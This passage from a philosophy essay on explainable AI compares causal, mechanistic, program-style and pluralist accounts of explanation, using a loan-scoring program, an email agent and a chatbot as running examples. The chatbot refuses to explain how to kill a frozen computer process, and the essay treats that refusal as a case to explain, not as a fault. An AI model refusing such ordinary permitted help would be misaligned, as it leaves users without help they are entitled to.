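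But Woodward's definition depends on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose she adds Program B's halfway score, holds it at 100 and changes the man's race to white for the last step only. The program then subtracts nothing and approves him, so race is a direct cause of the refusal relative to this larger set of variables. Editing the application couldn't reveal this, because it would change his race at both steps and the two effects would cancel out. Woodward's account therefore supports the auditor if the variables are inputs and outputs, and the mechanist if they include the program's parts.

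The two programs have the same explanation for this choice if the question is which of the man's details made the difference, because either program would also have refused a white man with the same finances. But the programs reached the decision in different ways, and some changes to their code would affect them differently. For example, if a programmer deleted the step that adds 30 points, Program B would start to discriminate against black applicants. A regulator who reviews updates needs to know that, although it doesn't affect why the program refused this man.

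An auditor can seldom establish that two systems agree on every input. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image with only black and white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. If a third program agrees with Program A on 1,000 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of applications from the same pool. She learns little about applications unlike those in the pool. For example, photographs of fruit with no written labels would not have distinguished CLIP from a classifier that ignores writing.

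Any contrast she has tested still holds. If both programs refuse the man at an income of 40 and approve him at 55, income was a cause of the refusal in both. But a general rule may be true of one program and false of the other, and she can't guarantee from 1,000 applications that no cause is missing. Reading the two programs might show whether the rule is true of each and whether a cause is missing.

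### Explanations that leave out the details

Around 1990, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended a type of explanation that does not specify the exact process. In one of their examples, a closed flask of water cracks as the water boils. Particular molecules broke the glass, but the boiling also explains the crack, because in boiling water some molecules were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough to break it. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, meaning that a general condition can ensure a result whichever detailed process brings it about. The term does not refer to computer programs.

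On this view, the man's finances explain why both programs refused him, because those finances ensure a score below 100 in either program. The word "kill" can explain an assistant's refusal whether a filter or the trained model reacts to it, and the explanation could remain true after the provider replaced one with the other. But the condition must in fact ensure the result, and outside tests support this only for inputs and systems like those tested.

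A separate defence concerns explanations that are partly false. LIME, a widely used method, alters an input many times, queries the system and fits a simple linear equation to the answers. In one example, it showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold", because the equation calculates something different from the original system and sometimes gives different answers.

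Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from models that misrepresent their subject. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not attract one another, but its predictions are roughly right under many conditions. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions keep the models simple and focus attention on the causes of interest, and Fleisher argues that LIME's false assumptions do the same.

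Physicists know under which conditions the gas law fails, and someone who relies on LIME's or CLEAR's equation should likewise know where it stops matching the system. LIME concentrates on small changes, so it may give no weight to a feature that matters only when it changes a lot. If that feature is race, the equation leaves out what the applicant most needs to know. Fleisher also acknowledges that current methods often identify different features as important.

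Agreement between methods would not be enough either. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that several methods can give the same wrong explanation. They also want each method to give consistent explanations for suitably related cases. These concerns don't apply to a counterfactual that an investigator has tested on the system itself, because the test doesn't use a second model in place of the original.

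Other philosophers deny that one kind of explanation has to serve every purpose. Yao distinguishes four kinds:

| Name | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic | To identify what in the model led to a particular output |
| Expectation | To describe how the model generally behaves |
| Explication | To make an output understandable to a particular person |
| Role | To justify using the model in its social setting |

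LIME is classified as a diagnostic method, and diagnostic methods are supposed to reveal mechanisms, but LIME works by querying the system. So even within one classification, "mechanism" can mean anything from an input's influence to the internal steps of a calculation.

Pluralism doesn't make every explanation acceptable. Yao insists that an explanation written for a particular person must still match what the model did. Schuster and Boge, also pluralists, expect the best kind of explanation to depend on the context. For example, someone debugging a model generally needs more faithful detail than a user deciding whether to trust a prediction. Pluralism can settle a dispute between people who are asking different questions. But if two auditors disagree about whether race made a difference to the man's refusal, and they mean the same contrast and the same variables, at least one of them is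 wrong.

### Causes and justifications

The refused man may want to know both what caused the refusal and whether the lender was right to refuse him. Fleisher calls the moral reasons for someone's treatment a normative explanation. A lender might tell the man that his low income suggested he would not repay. Fleisher argues that this is a genuine normative explanation only if that reason drove the decision. If the program refused him because of his race, the lender has not given him the explanation it owes him, even if his income would have been a good reason.

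A stated reason can meet this condition and still mislead. If a man's income and race each cause a lender to refuse him a loan, "your income was too low" gives a real cause and may be a respectable reason. But it doesn't justify the refusal, because he would have got the loan if he had been white. To justify a refusal, a lender must therefore also show that no unacceptable cause made a difference, which requires something closer to Baron's complete list.

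A justification may also be discovered too late to have caused the decision. Suppose the lender later finds that the man had a large undeclared debt. The debt might have justified refusing him, but it was not why the program did so, because the program had no record of it.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle what is justified. Researchers might trace every step that leads an assistant to refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process, and people could still disagree about whether it should answer. Yao similarly distinguishes whether a doctor made a mistake in a prescription from whether this person was qualified to prescribe at all.

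### Choices, refusals and omissions

These positions have different implications for the refused loan, for the assistant that won't explain how to kill a process, and for the email agent that sent no alert about a bill:

| Position | Loan decision | Refusal | Missing alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward's definition of a cause, as Baron applies it | Income is a cause if changing it can reverse the decision | "Kill" is a cause if replacing it changes how often the assistant refuses | The due date's location is a cause if moving it into the email makes an alert more likely |
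| Buijsman; White and d'Avila Garcez | The explanation also needs an approximate scoring rule | It needs a rule that also covers similar questions | It needs a rule about which emails lead to alerts |
| Mechanists | The tests are evidence, but a full explanation gives the steps from application to score | It identifies the part that reacts to the word, and how | It describes how the agent produces alerts and where the process stopped |
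| Program explanation | Low income explains the decision if it ensures a low score by any route | "Kill" explains the refusal whichever part reacts | The date's location explains the silence if it prevents an alert by any route |
| Fleisher | A simplified rule can explain if it captures the relevant causes | The same | The same |
| Pluralists | An applicant and a programmer may need different answers | A user and a safety engineer may too | So may the agent's owner and its developer |

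Woodward's definition applies to omissions without special difficulty. An investigator can treat the alert as a variable with two values, sent and not sent, and see what changes it, without deciding whether an absence can be a cause. Omissions are harder for a mechanist, because an alert that was never sent has no parts to describe. The mechanist has to describe the process that would normally produce an alert and identify the step that did not happen.

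For an agent, outside evidence can supply some of the mechanism. The mailbox, the language model and the alert tool are all parts of the agent, and its log records what passed between them. If the log shows that the agent opened the email but never opened the attached PDF, we know where the process stopped. Switching off a safety filter can show whether it caused a refusal, without anyone reading the model's weights. These explanations describe the agent's mechanism but only the model's behaviour. They can establish that the model left the PDF closed, but not which internal steps led it to do so.
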